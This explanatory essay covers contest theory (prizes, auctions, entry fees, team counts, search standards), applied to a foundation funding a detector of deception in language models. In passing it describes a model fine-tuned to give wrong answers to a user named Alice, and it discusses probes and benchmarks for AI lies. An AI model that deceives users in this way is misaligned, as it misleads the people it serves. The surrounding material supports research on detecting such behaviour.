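# How many teams to invite to a research contest: theory, evidence and the funding of AI safety research

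## What a research contest is and what its sponsor must decide

In a research contest, a sponsor has several teams work on the same problem and pays for the best result. The sponsor can be a government, a company or a foundation, and a team can be a firm, a laboratory or a single researcher. Ding and Wolfstetter (2009), in *Prizes and Lemons*, give two early examples. The British Parliament offered £20,000 in 1714 for a method of determining longitude at sea, and Napoleon offered 12,000 francs in 1795 for a way to preserve food, a prize that Nicolas Appert won by inventing canning. In recent decades, the US Federal Communications Commission has used a contest to get high-definition television technology, and NASA has used one to find ways of transmitting power on the moon. Funders of AI safety research, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, face the same decisions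 as these sponsors when they call for work on a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve.

### Why an ordinary contract fails

A buyer and a seller normally sign a contract that states what the seller must do or deliver, and a court can enforce it. Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, argues that such contracts often fail for research because outsiders cannot observe the inputs and a court cannot verify the results.

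Suppose a foundation wants a better test for deception in AI models, meaning a method that flags when a language model is trying to mislead people. If the foundation pays a team for its effort, it can count hours and invoices, but it can't tell whether the team worked on the hard part of the problem. A poor test at the end doesn't prove that the team made little effort, because research is partly luck.

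Suppose instead that the sponsor pays for quality, with a bonus if the test "reliably detects deception". Someone then has to establish which of a model's statements were deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. In one of their cases, developers have fine-tuned a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. The answers mislead Alice, but the model is probably following a trained reflex rather than trying to make her believe anything. They raise similar doubts about models told to play a deceptive character, and about prompts that may have changed what the model believes. Two competent experts could therefore disagree about the same transcript, and the losing side in a lawsuit over the bonus could use that disagreement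 to contest the decision.

Anyone can check a benchmark score, so a sponsor could write one into the contract, but it would then be paying for training on the benchmark rather than for a test that works elsewhere. One candidate would be Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four language models. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that on one of the benchmark's seven datasets, only one of its three probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) detects the lies, and it is the one trained on the benchmark itself. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes baseline methods that often fail when researchers move them from one type of lie to another.

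The theory depends on a distinction between *observable* and *verifiable* quality. *Innovation Contests with Entry Auction* (Giebe, 2010) assumes that the sponsor and the team can both see how good a result is once it exists, but that neither can prove it to a third party, so no contract can make payment depend on it. For the foundation, this would mean that its researchers can judge a new test by running it on their models and reading the cases it flags. That assumption is somewhat generous. If Smith and colleagues are right, the researchers may misjudge the entries too, and a contest then rewards whatever impresses them. Better-labelled data would help, and the UK AI Security Institute has released some, with labels based on what the model believed.

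In a contest, the sponsor commits to paying a stated sum to somebody, so a court need only check whether it paid. Since the sum is the same whichever team gets it, the sponsor may as well choose the best entry, as Letina and Schmutzler point out in *Inducing Variety*. Teams can foresee this, so they have a reason to work. Letina, Liu and Netzer (2023) mention that a contest also commits a lenient reviewer to punishing idle teams instead of letting them off.

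The teams still have to believe that the sponsor will award the prize as promised. Ding and Wolfstetter note that astronomers with their own agenda dominated the longitude committee and tried to withhold the prize from John Harrison, whose clock had solved the problem.

### Prize, auction and entry fee

Suppose the foundation invites two teams. Each can make one *draw*, a costly research attempt whose quality is random. A draw costs $200,000 and produces a test whose value to the foundation is equally likely to be any amount from nothing to $3 million. The figures are invented, but the reasoning follows Ding and Wolfstetter's two-team model.

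In a **fixed-prize tournament** the foundation announces a sum in advance and pays it for the best entry. Each team wins half the time, so a prize of $400,000 just covers each team's cost on average. With a smaller prize the teams would sometimes not try, and the foundation might get nothing. The better of the two tests is worth $2 million on average, which leaves the foundation $1.6 million after paying the prize.

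In a **first-price auction** the foundation doesn't announce a prize amount. The teams do the research first, then each submits its test with a price, and the foundation buys the entry with the largest gap between quality and price. Suppose a team's test is worth $2.4 million. The team doesn't know the value of the other team's test, but if that test is worse, it is worth $1.2 million on average. In equilibrium the team asks for the difference, $1.2 million. Over all possible outcomes, the winning test is worth $2 million on average, of which the winner collects $1 million and the foundation keeps only the other $1 million.

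Under the auction, each team has an even chance of collecting an average of $1 million and spends $200,000, so it expects to come out $300,000 ahead. This surplus over cost is the team's **rent**. The foundation can take it back with an **entry fee**, which each team pays before the research starts for the right to compete. With a fee of $300,000, the teams expect to break even and the foundation is back at $1.6 million, the same as with the prize. If it can't charge the fee, the foundation does worse with the auction than with the prize.

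A sponsor often can't charge an entry fee. Che and Gale (2000), in *Optimal Design of Research Contests*, cite legal restrictions and the risk of bankruptcy as limits on such fees, and a university group that struggles to find $200,000 for the research is unlikely to have another $300,000 to pay up front. Some sponsors may instead have to pay teams to take part. Protopappas and Rietzke (2025), in *Incentivizing variety in innovation contests with specialized suppliers*, treat such a subsidy as a negative entry fee.

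Paying the winner the measured gap between the two tests wouldn't work, because quality can't be verified and the foundation could always claim that the runner-up was nearly as good. Paying the winner the price it asked for avoids this dispute, because the amount doesn't depend on a measurement.

### Three choices and two aims

The sponsor has to choose how many teams to invite, in what form to pay, and how much.

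Letina and Schmutzler describe the form of payment as a list of prices, published by the sponsor, that teams may ask for. A list with one price is a fixed-prize tournament, a list with every price is an auction, and a list with one low and one high price falls in between. *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2020) studies sponsors who reward the innovator partly with the contract to put the idea into practice, rather than only with cash. The foundation could do something similar by hiring the winning team to build its test into the safety checks of AI developers.

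The prize the sponsor must offer depends on the number of teams. If n equal teams each make one draw, each wins with probability 1/n, so the prize has to be at least n times the cost of a draw. At $200,000 a draw, that is $400,000 for two teams and $2 million for ten. Although the sponsor pays only the winner, the prize has to be large enough to cover the cost of the losing attempts too.

How many teams the foundation should want depends on its goal. If it wants a deception test, only the best entry may matter, because a test is software that every developer can run. Giebe's model similarly assumes that the buyer can use only one innovation, and *Crowdsearch* (2023) gives the highest quality of submission as the usual objective in research tournaments. If the foundation instead wants labelled examples of deception, or wants to draw new researchers into the field, every entry counts and the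 aim is the sum of all results. In the running example, going from two teams to ten raises the expected sum from $3 million to $15 million, but raises the expected best result only from $2 million to about $2.7 million.

Real programmes can fall between these aims. For example, two tests that miss different kinds of lie may be worth more together than the better one alone. Still, a sponsor needs to know which aim is closer to its own before it can say whether ten teams are too many.

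### What luck does to the best of n

A sponsor who wants the best single result needs to know the expected value of the best of n independent draws. If F(x) is the probability that one draw falls below x, then F(x)ⁿ is the probability that all n do, and the expected value of the best can be calculated from that. For draws spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is n/(n + 1). The table gives it for three distributions.

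| Distribution of one draw | Average draw | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform on 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Standard normal | 0.00 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 |
| Pareto, P(X > x) = 1/x² | 2.00 | 2.67 | 4.06 | 5.68 |

In every row the best result improves with more draws, but each extra draw adds less than the one before. How fast the gains shrink depends on the distribution. The uniform distribution has a maximum, and five draws already get most of the way to it, so five more raise the best result by only 9 per cent. The Pareto distribution has a *heavy tail*, meaning that results far above the average are rare but not negligible, so five more draws raise the best result by 40 per cent.

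The normal row is in standard deviations, so the gain from adding teams is proportional to the amount of luck. If the value of a test varies between equally good teams with a standard deviation of $500,000, going from five teams to ten is worth about $190,000, compared with $19,000 if the standard deviation is $50,000. With no luck, more teams of the same ability and effort add nothing.

With the uniform values above, a third team raises the expected best by $250,000 and costs $200,000, while a fourth adds only $150,000, so the foundation should stop at three. If the values of the tests instead followed a Pareto distribution with the same average of $1.5 million, and each team still cost $200,000, the foundation should invite eleven.

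A deception test's accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, so the first row seems to fit. But the test's value to the foundation could be much more uneven, if only a very reliable test would change anyone's decision about releasing a model. Drugov and Ryvkin (2018) report in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* that heavy tails are common in the sales of creative and innovative products, which is suggestive but only indirect evidence here. A sponsor who runs only one contest will probably get less than the Pareto average, because rare giant successes raise that average. The best of ten draws averages 5.68 but has a median of about 3.9.

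The table also assumes that the draws are independent, but ten teams may not supply ten independent draws. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception. All eight are linear, and they differ most in their training data. If every team starts from the same sort of probe, the teams will tend to fail together.

### The basic conflict

So far each team has made one draw, however many rivals it had. But real teams choose how hard to work, and the number of rivals affects that choice.

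Giebe's model shows the mechanism. Count each team's effort in draws and suppose all teams are equally able. A team that makes k of the K draws in the whole contest wins with probability k/K, and it goes on adding draws until the last one raises its chance of winning by just enough to cover the cost. With a prize P, a cost c per draw and n teams, each team ends up making

k = (n − 1)P / (n²c)

draws. If the prize is twenty times the cost of a draw, that comes to 5 draws per team with two teams, 3.2 with five and 1.8 with ten. This fall in a team's effort when another competitor lowers its chance of winning is the *discouragement effect*. Against it stands the *parallel-path effect*, the gain in the expected best result from having more independent attempts.

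In this example the total number of draws still rises, from 10 to 16 to 18. But five times as many teams make less than twice as many draws, and each extra team adds a fixed cost (an office, a computing set-up, weeks of reading). With uniform quality the best result rises from 0.91 to 0.95, which is hardly worth the fixed costs of eight more teams. With the Pareto distribution it rises from 5.68 to 7.57, which may be worth it.

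When results depend only on effort and ability, adding teams can make the best result worse. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (2025) proves that, if prizes stay fixed, admitting one more contestant lowers the expected highest individual effort. Such reasoning is behind the advice to keep contests very small, often to two teams.

Adding contestants does not always reduce each researcher's effort, although Taylor's own argument against free entry was that it does. Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026), in *Search Contests*, found a term missing from his derivation. When attempts are cheap and each team can make only a limited number, adding a rival can make every team hold out for a better result, because a mediocre entry is less likely to win. In their model, discouragement outweighs this *selectivity effect* once there are enough teams.

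## Theory: why two teams are often said to be enough

The best-known case for inviting only two teams comes from Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*. They study a fixed-prize tournament whose sponsor can charge teams to enter. Inviting two teams is then the cheapest way to buy a given amount of research, provided the differences between teams meet a certain condition. This result depends on the entry fee. Under the same assumptions about research, a sponsor who can't charge a fee may do much better with six teams than with two.

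### How a prize turns into draws

In Fullerton and McAfee's model, each team decides once, at the start, how many draws to make, rather than looking at each result before deciding whether to try again, as Taylor's teams do. As before, a team's chance of winning is its share of all draws.

Write z for one team's draws, Z for the total over all teams, P for the prize, c for the cost of a draw and g for the fixed cost of taking part. The team's expected profit is

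Pz/Z − cz − g.

This is highest when P(Z − z)/Z² = c. For n teams with equal costs, Z = nz, and the condition reduces to the earlier formula for draws per team,

z = (n − 1)P/(n²c).

On average each team collects P/n and spends (n − 1)P/n² on draws. The difference is P/n², so the team's rent is P/n² − g.

Two teams together spend only half of the prize on draws, while six spend five-sixths of it. The rest is profit for the teams, so a smaller field leaves them with more of the sponsor's money, unless the sponsor can get it back.

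### The same contest with and without an entry fee

Suppose the foundation that wants a deception test decides to buy 100 draws in total. A draw costs 1 and taking part costs 3, in units of $10,000. The foundation then has to offer a prize of 100n/(n − 1), which follows from rearranging the formula for z.

If the foundation can charge an entry fee equal to the rent, the teams only break even. The foundation then pays what the research costs, which is 100 for the draws plus 3 for each team, or 100 + 3n for n teams. A single team would win the prize however little it did, so the foundation needs at least two. Its net cost is lowest with two teams, at 106.

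| Teams | Draws per team | Prize needed | Rent per team | Net cost with entry fees | Cost without fees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50 | 200 | 47 | 106 | 200 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 150 | 13.7 | 109 | 150 |
| 4 | 25 | 133.3 | 5.3 | 112 | 133.3 |
| 5 | 20 | 125 | 2 | 115 | 125 |
| 6 | 16.7 | 120 | 0.3 | 118 | 120 |
| 7 | 14.3 | 116.7 | −0.6 | 121 | (a team stays away) |

Without fees, the foundation pays the whole prize and the teams keep their rent. With two teams, it now pays 200, of which 94 is rent. Each further team adds a fixed cost of 3 but makes the others compete harder, and the rent shrinks much faster than the fixed costs grow. The foundation's cost therefore falls until there are six teams, when it is 120. A seventh team would expect a loss unless the foundation raised the prize to 147.

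The best number of teams changes gradually between these extremes. If the foundation can charge each team at most 5 ($50,000), inviting four teams costs least, about 113. If it can charge at most 2, inviting five costs least, 115.

The number of teams also depends on the fixed cost of taking part. If that cost were 30 instead of 3, a third team would stay away at the prize needed, so the contest would have two teams even without entry fees. If it were 0.3, eighteen teams would take part for a prize of about 106. A sponsor who can't charge for entry should therefore first consider a team's fixed cost.

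The last column of the table usually applies to funders of academic research. To run the two-team contest for 106, the foundation would have to collect $470,000 from each group before the work began. Each group would then spend another $530,000 on the research, with an even chance of getting nothing back. Few university groups could pay such a fee, and without it the main argument for inviting two teams no longer holds.

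A two-team contest is also risky for the sponsor because if one team drops out and the other knows, the remaining team has no reason to do more than submit something. In the six-team contest, losing one team would cut the total from 100 draws to 96.

### Teams with different costs

So far every team has paid the same for a draw. Fullerton and McAfee let the costs differ. Teams with lower costs then make more draws and win more often. If team i pays cᵢ per draw and the costs per draw of the n teams add up to S, team i's share of all draws is 1 − (n − 1)cᵢ/S, and its profit is the prize times the square of that share, minus g. A team whose cost per draw is too high makes no draws.

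If two teams pay 1 and 1.5 per draw, the foundation must offer a prize of 250 to get its 100 draws. The cheaper team makes 60 draws and the other makes 40, and their rents are 87 and 37. Because the foundation must charge every team the same entry fee, it can charge each only 37, which leaves a net cost of 176. If a third team that pays 2 per draw joins, the required prize falls to 225, but that team expects to lose slightly even without a fee. The foundation therefore has to give up its fees, and its net cost rises to about 226.

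Fullerton and McAfee prove that inviting two teams is cheapest if the teams' costs meet one condition. When the teams are ranked from lowest cost to highest, the ratio of each team's cost to the average cost of all teams up to and including it must never fall. The example meets this condition, since the ratio rises from 1 to 1.2 to 1.33.

The cost does fall with more teams when one team is much better than the rest and the rest are alike. Suppose the first team pays 1 per draw and all the others pay 2. After fees, two teams then cost about 239 and four cost about 226. The strong team makes less effort when it faces only one weak rival. A third and a fourth team put it under more pressure, and their draws cost no more than the second team's.

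Even so, for fields of this shape (one strong team and any number of equal weaker ones), the cost formula implies that two teams cost at most about 17 per cent more than the best number. In *On the optimality of small research tournaments*, Dizdar (2021) considers every possible pattern of costs, provided each team's cost per draw is constant. Dizdar calls the original condition "fairly restrictive" and replaces it with a worst-case bound on how much more a sponsor can pay for a given total effort by inviting only the two most efficient teams. The bound is sharp, meaning that no tighter bound holds in every case. Dizdar concludes that the smallest tournament remains attractive, "with some notable exceptions".

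That is good support for two teams as a rule of thumb when teams' costs differ in ways the sponsor can't determine. But it complements a theorem that assumes entry fees, and it shouldn't reassure a sponsor who can't charge fees. In the table above, two teams without fees cost 67 per cent more than six.

### Finding the best two

All of this assumes that the sponsor picks the most efficient teams, and a wrong choice does more harm when there are few teams. In the earlier example, a prize of 200 gets 100 draws from two teams that each pay 1 per draw. If the foundation picks one such team and one that pays 2, it gets only 67. With six teams and a prize of 120, one bad pick hardly matters, because the team that pays 2 gives up and the other five make 96 draws between them.

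Letting teams decide for themselves whether to enter doesn't reliably work either. Once two teams have entered, a third may stay out because it would face two competitors, even if it is better than one of them. Fullerton and McAfee show that the excluded team's cost per draw must be at least two-thirds that of any entrant, so it could still be up to a third lower. With six entrants, the minimum is 30/31.

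The obvious remedy is to auction the places. Each team submits a bid, the highest bidders get in, and each winner pays the highest losing bid. But the best teams may not bid the most, even though they have the most to gain from the contest.

A team's bid matters only when the team is on the borderline of getting in. If better teams bid more, a borderline team is the weakest entrant. So each team should bid what it would earn as the weakest entrant, which for a strong team means what it would earn against even stronger rivals.

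Suppose there are two places and each team's cost per draw is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If a team with cost 0.8 is on the borderline of winning a place, its rival's cost lies anywhere between 0 and 0.8. For a borderline team with cost 0.2, the range is 0 to 0.2. Only the ratio of the rival's cost to the team's own affects the chance of winning the contest, and in both cases that ratio is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Both teams therefore bid the same amount, about 11 per cent of the prize, minus the fixed cost, so the auction selects teams no better than a lottery would.

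If costs instead lie between 1 and 2, the auction selects the better teams. The lowest-cost team possible bids 25 per cent of the prize and the highest-cost team 18 per cent, again less the fixed cost. More generally, let H(c) be the probability that a team's cost is below c, and h(c) the corresponding density. Fullerton and McAfee find that better teams bid more if c·h(c)/H(c) falls as c rises, and that worse teams bid more if it rises. A sponsor is unlikely to know which case applies.

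The auction works less well when some teams start with better existing work than others. Suppose a laboratory has a nearly finished deception test. If the best existing test in the contest is good enough, no team finds it worthwhile to do more research. With a prize of 200 and a cost of 1 per draw, this happens once the test beats about 99.5 per cent of what a draw could produce, because a new draw then has only about one chance in 200 of beating it. If the laboratory's test is that good and it only just wins a place, its rivals will all have better tests, nobody will do more research, and it will be certain to lose. It should therefore bid nothing, although it is one of the strongest candidates. Fullerton and McAfee prove that no bidding equilibrium of this auction reliably picks the best teams in such a case. The same problem arises if each winner pays its own bid.

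In their alternative, every bidder pays its bid, even if it isn't admitted, and each admitted team immediately receives a fixed sum, the interim prize. The admitted teams then compete for the main prize as before.

Under these rules, a slightly stronger team bids what a slightly weaker one would, plus the value of its better chance of getting in. That value can't be negative, because a team can choose to do no research once admitted, and the interim prize makes it positive. Stronger teams therefore always bid more. The interim prize costs the sponsor nothing on average, because teams raise their bids by as much as they expect to receive from it.

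A foundation is unlikely to ask twenty university groups for non-refundable payments when most of them would get nothing in return. Giebe suggests that the "bid" could instead be what a team spends on writing a detailed proposal or building a prototype. Every applicant spends this whether or not it is shortlisted, and one might expect the most able teams to submit the best proposals. A payment to each shortlisted team would then serve as the interim prize.

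This may well help a funder pick good teams, but it doesn't restore the argument for inviting only two, because the funder never receives the money that applicants spend on proposals. The foundation would still pay 200 for two teams and 120 for six. Applicants would also be tempted to spend heavily on their proposals, since each of the two places is worth 47 to the team that gets it.

### When each team brings something of its own

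In Fullerton and McAfee's model, all teams supply the same thing, so one team's fiftieth draw is worth as much as a newcomer's first. If the best teams are already in the contest, a newcomer adds a fixed cost and offers nothing the others couldn't supply for the same price or less.

Giebe changes this by giving each team some free draws, which can stand for its expertise, work it has already done, or a different approach to the problem. Additional draws cost every team the same. Abler teams, which start with more free draws, do not win more often. Each team's free and paid draws still add up to (n − 1)P/(n²c), so an abler team buys fewer draws and spends less.

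The sponsor recovers part of this saving through the entry auction, where each winner pays the highest losing bid. The example then needs only one correction. If the best team left outside has a free draws, the foundation's net cost for 100 draws, free ones included, is

100 + 3n − na.

Suppose twenty groups apply, and each has earlier work worth between 0 and 10 draws, with every amount equally likely. With two places, the best group left out is the third-best of the twenty, whose earlier work is worth 8.6 draws on average, and the net cost is about 89. With seven places, the best group left out is the eighth-best, whose earlier work is worth 6.2 draws on average, and the net cost falls to about 78. With ten places, the net cost rises to about 82, because the foundation has to lower the fee to what even weaker groups would pay. Seven places give the lowest net cost in this example, even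 though the foundation can charge for entry.

If the earlier work is worth at most one draw, two teams are best again, at 104 against 107 for three. The best number of teams therefore depends on whether a typical group's head start is worth more than the cost of getting the group started. It may not be in fields where newcomers need months of reading and an expensive computing set-up before they can try anything.

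Giebe also assumes that each free draw is independent of the others. But groups that have all worked on similar probes may well fail together, so the model's case for inviting more groups is strongest when the sponsor can choose ones that differ.

### Shortlisting from a crowd

*When Everyone Can Submit* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) concludes that two teams are enough even without an entry fee. The paper starts from the problem that generative AI has made it easy to enter contests on data-science platforms such as Kaggle, so judging every entry has become slow and expensive. Many platforms now admit only a shortlist.

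In the model, the sponsor ranks all applicants by ability, admits the best few, and publishes the score of the best applicant it rejected. Those admitted therefore know that all their rivals scored higher than that. Each then chooses how well to perform. A better performance takes proportionally more effort, and an abler contestant needs less effort for the same performance. The best performance always wins.

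For both aims that Liu and colleagues consider, the sponsor should put all the money into one prize. If it wants the highest single performance, it should admit exactly two contestants. If it wants the largest total, the length of the shortlist makes no difference.

A contest with very many applicants shows where these results come from. The shortlisted contestants are almost equally able, and they compete so hard that they spend practically the whole prize on their performances, whether there are two of them or twenty. The size of the shortlist changes only how that total is divided. With two contestants, the better performance accounts for two-thirds of it on average. The best performance accounts for three-fifths with three contestants, five-ninths with five, and about half with no shortlist. Shortlisting two contestants therefore raises the average best performance by a factor of 4/3,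 the gain that Liu and colleagues report. Their proof that two is the best number relies on there being very many applicants.

The sponsor needs no entry fee here because the contestants have almost no rent left for it to recover. Luck plays no part, and a contestant who falls just short of its rival gets nothing, so both spend more to avoid losing narrowly. In Fullerton and McAfee's contest, a team that makes fewer draws than its rival may still win, so neither finds it worth spending as much, and half the prize is left over.

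But contestants who expect to earn almost nothing can't cover a fixed cost. If taking part cost 3, as in the foundation's contest, two evenly matched groups would both expect a loss. Liu and colleagues leave such costs out. Their sponsor also has to judge ability before the contest, although in their numerical experiments the results hold despite some error in that judgement.

The result on totals is probably more useful to a funder. A foundation that wants labelled examples of deception, and can use all of them, could base the size of its shortlist on how many entries its staff have time to check. The advice to admit two teams is harder to apply to a deception test, because the model leaves out the chance that both of the strongest teams try an approach that doesn't work. Che and Gale's auction, which also ends up with two suppliers, leaves out the same possibility.

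## Theory: teams that search until they find something good enough

In Taylor's model, teams look at the result of each attempt before deciding whether to make another. Real research groups are more likely to work this way than to fix their number of draws in advance, as Fullerton and McAfee's teams do. If teams can search for as long as they like, two is again the best number to invite, even when the sponsor can't charge an entry fee, but ten do almost as well. If a deadline allows only a few attempts, ten can do more than twice as well as two.

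### A standard that each team sets for itself

Each team in Taylor's model can make one draw per period until the deadline. It pays the same cost for every draw, sees the result, and keeps its best result so far. It doesn't see its rivals' results. The number of periods is the *search depth*, the largest number of draws a team can make.

Fullerton, Linster and colleagues (1999), in *Acquisition Reform*, explain the model to readers who work in defence procurement. Taylor proved that a team does best to choose a standard at the outset, search until a draw meets it, and then stop. The team has no reason to lower its standard as the deadline approaches, because it can't lose the best result it already holds. Another draw is worthwhile only if it would raise the team's chance of winning by enough to cover the cost, and that doesn't depend on how many periods remain. Ozdenoren and Erkurt also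 study contests in which a team loses every result it passes over, as an employer may lose a candidate it didn't hire at once. Teams in those contests do lower their standards towards the end.

Fullerton and colleagues concluded that the Pentagon should stop overseeing how hard each contractor works and instead watch the length of the contest and the number of competitors. That advice, like Taylor's advice against free entry, relies on knowing how teams respond to more competitors, and Taylor's derivation of that response left out a term.

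### The missing term

Suppose the foundation offers $1 million for a deception test, a draw costs $10,000, and each team has time for ten draws before the deadline. With two teams, Ozdenoren and Erkurt's equilibrium condition implies that each team stops once it draws a result in the top 5 per cent of possible results. Each team then has a 60 per cent chance of using all ten draws without getting a result that good.

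If a team stops when its best draw only just meets the standard, it wins only if its rival never meets the standard, which happens 60 per cent of the time. If it pays for another draw, it has a 5 per cent chance of a second result that meets the standard, which would win 80 per cent of the time on average (always if the rival has failed, and half the time if it hasn't). The extra draw therefore offers a 5 per cent chance of gaining 20 percentage points. That is worth $10,000, the same as the draw costs, so the team is indifferent between stopping and drawing again.

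Now a third team joins and adopts the same standard. A borderline result wins only if both rivals fail to meet the standard, so its chance of winning drops from 60 to 36 per cent. The chance for a typical result above the standard drops less, from 80 to 65 per cent. The gap widens from 20 points to 29, which makes an extra draw worth about $14,700. All three teams therefore want to keep searching, and in the new equilibrium each holds out for a result in the top 3.9 per cent.

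This is the selectivity effect, in which a new rival lowers the value of a mediocre result by more than it lowers the value of a good one.

For the general condition, let A be the chance that a team uses up its draws without meeting its standard, V a team's rent, n the number of teams and P the prize. Treating n as a continuous number, Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that another team raises the standard exactly when

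V ln(1/A) > P(1 − Aⁿ)/n².

The right-hand side is the loss from sharing the chance of the prize among more teams. Taylor counted that loss but left out the left-hand side, which arises because a team's best rival result tends to be better when it has more rivals. Without the left-hand side, every new team appears to lower the standard.

Taylor has since corrected the claim himself. Ozdenoren and Erkurt report that Brookins, Usvitskiy and Taylor, in *The Neglected Encouragement Effect in Small-Scale Research Tournaments* (2026), independently found the same omission. Their model, in which results arrive at random moments, is the limit of the once-per-period model as draws become very small and very frequent. Because the two derivations agree, there is little doubt about the mathematics.

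### Why selectivity needs rents

The missing term is proportional to the rent V, so it is zero when there are no rents. The two-team example shows why. A team earns its rent when its rival misses the standard. Either the team meets the standard alone (a chance of 0.6 × 0.4, or 24 per cent), or both teams fail and its entry is the better of the two (half of 36 per cent, or 18 per cent). Together these chances are worth $420,000. The team can also win when both meet the standard, a chance worth another $80,000, but it spends $80,000 on draws, eight on average. Its expected profit is therefore the $420,000 it expects to collect from the cases where its rival fails.

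A borderline result can win only if the rivals fail. If they are almost certain to succeed, such a result is already almost worthless, and adding another rival barely reduces its value. The extra rival then mainly reduces the chance of winning with a good result, so each team lowers its standard.

More teams make it more likely that at least one rival succeeds, so adding teams eventually stops making each team more selective. Ozdenoren and Erkurt prove that the standard can rise to a single peak as teams join and must then fall. If a draw costs a large enough share of the prize, the standard falls from the start. The table gives the share of possible results that a team would accept, for a prize of $1 million and a cost of $10,000 per draw. A smaller share means a higher standard.

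| Search depth | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams | 20 teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 draws | 10.3% | 7.6% | 5.7% | 4.2% | 3.4% |
| 10 draws | 5.0% | 3.9% | 3.2% | 3.5% | 17% |
| Unlimited | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 20% |

With two draws per team, the standard rises as teams are added until there are nearly thirty. With ten draws, it peaks at seven teams. With unlimited draws, it falls from the start, as Taylor said it always would. This fits a result that Ozdenoren and Erkurt report from the other paper, in which the peak comes at fewer teams in longer contests.

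The correction matters most for a sponsor who is choosing between, say, two teams and five. It affects Taylor's advice against free entry less, because if anyone may enter, teams keep arriving until hardly any rent is left, and by then each new team lowers the standard of the others.

### Unlimited draws

The last row of the table follows from a short argument. Suppose each of n teams can search for as long as it likes and stops at the first draw that meets a common standard. Let p be the probability that a draw meets the standard, and c the cost of a draw.

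Every rival will eventually meet the standard, so a result that only just meets it is certain to lose. Stopping with such a result is worth nothing. At the standard a team is indifferent between stopping and going on, so going on must be worth nothing either. One more draw costs c and meets the standard with probability p. If it does, the team has the same chance as every other team of having the best result, 1/n. Going on is therefore worth nothing when

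pP/n − c = 0, or p = nc/P.

On average, a team makes 1/p = P/(nc) draws and spends P/n on them. The n teams together therefore spend the whole prize, P, on research on average, and no team earns a rent. None of this depends on the distribution of results. Teams choose the same percentage whether the results are uniform or have a heavy tail, although the quality it corresponds to is very different.

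If the prize is $1 million and each draw costs $10,000, two teams will each search until they find a result in the top 2 per cent, which takes 50 draws on average. Ten teams will each stop at a result in the top 10 per cent, which takes 10 draws on average. Either way, the foundation gets an average of 100 draws in total.

Getting 100 draws from two teams required a prize of $2 million in Fullerton and McAfee's contest, but $1 million is enough when teams search until they find something good enough. If teams commit to a number of draws in advance, one may win with a modest effort because its rival is unlucky. If they can respond to their own bad luck, the unlucky team keeps searching, so its rival can't count on winning that way. The foundation therefore has nothing to recover through an entry fee, and the main obstacle to a two-team contest disappears.

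The fixed cost of taking part is still an obstacle, as it was in Liu and colleagues' contest. Ozdenoren and Erkurt leave it out too, but their results on multiple prizes suggest a remedy. If the sponsor also pays the lower-ranked teams, each team's expected profit before the fixed cost equals the prize for last place. If taking part costs $30,000, as in the earlier example, the foundation could pay the winner $1.03 million and the loser $30,000, and both teams would expect to break even. The total of $1.06 million is what the two-team contest in the previous section cost after entry fees, but here the foundation charges no fees. With ten teams, the total would be $1.3 million. In either case, the foundation must be able to tell serious entries from empty ones, or people will enter just to collect the $30,000.

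In this model, the teams search just as hard however the sponsor divides the rest of the money among the ranks above the last, even if it all goes to the winner.

### Two teams or ten

The number of teams affects the quality of the best result, even though it doesn't change the total number of draws. On the Pareto distribution from the opening table, where an average draw is worth 2, the expected best result is 18.9 with two teams, 18.2 with five and 17.9 with ten. Two is the best number, but it is only about 5 per cent better than ten. Even with a hundred teams making one draw each, the expected best result is 17.7.

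Two teams do better than a hundred because each can decide whether to keep searching after seeing what it has found. When a hundred teams make one draw each, some contests produce several excellent results, of which the sponsor needs only one, and others produce none. A team searching for something in the top 2 per cent keeps drawing until it finds it. The chance that the winning entry is among the top 1 per cent of possible results is 75 per cent with two teams, 70 per cent with three, 65 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred.

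Those percentages don't depend on the distribution either, and Ozdenoren and Erkurt use this fact in their theorem on the number of teams. They show that if a contest adds a team but total spending stays the same, it becomes less likely to exceed any given level of quality that is in doubt. So with unlimited draws, and a prize chosen to suit the number of teams, two teams are best for every continuous distribution of results.

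But two teams take much longer. If a draw takes a month, a team that stops only when it finds a result in the top 2 per cent needs 50 months on average, and about one such team in eight needs more than 100. Both teams will have finished after about 75 months on average, compared with about 28 months for all ten teams in the larger contest. Few sponsors would wait almost four more years for a 5 per cent better result. In AI safety, the wait could make the result useless, because the models that a test has to work on may be out of date within a year.

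### When the deadline comes first

A sponsor that can't wait has to set a deadline, which limits how many draws each team can make. If each team has time for only one draw, it has nothing to decide, and the expected best results are those in the opening table. The next table covers the range between one draw and unlimited draws for the Pareto distribution. The prize is $1 million in every case, and each team responds to the number of rivals as the theory predicts.

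| Search depth | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 draw | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| 2 draws | 3.6 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| 10 draws | 7.5 | 11.9 | 16.6 |
| Unlimited | 18.9 | 18.2 | 17.9 |

When each team has time for at most ten draws, ten teams still do more than twice as well as two. The foundation's $1 million prize would pay for 100 draws, but two teams have time for only 20 and make about 16. They would spend about $160,000 on research and keep the other $840,000. Ten teams make about 85 draws and keep only about $145,000 between them.

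The foundation could offer two teams less money, but it can't get more than 20 draws from them however much it offers, and the best of 20 draws averages only 8.0. If an average draw is worth $1.5 million, as in the foundation's earlier example, going from two teams to ten raises the expected best result by at least $6.5 million and costs at most $1 million more. If results were instead uniformly distributed with the same average value, the best of 20 draws would already be worth about $2.86 million on average, out of a possible $3 million, so any number of further teams could add at most about $140,000.

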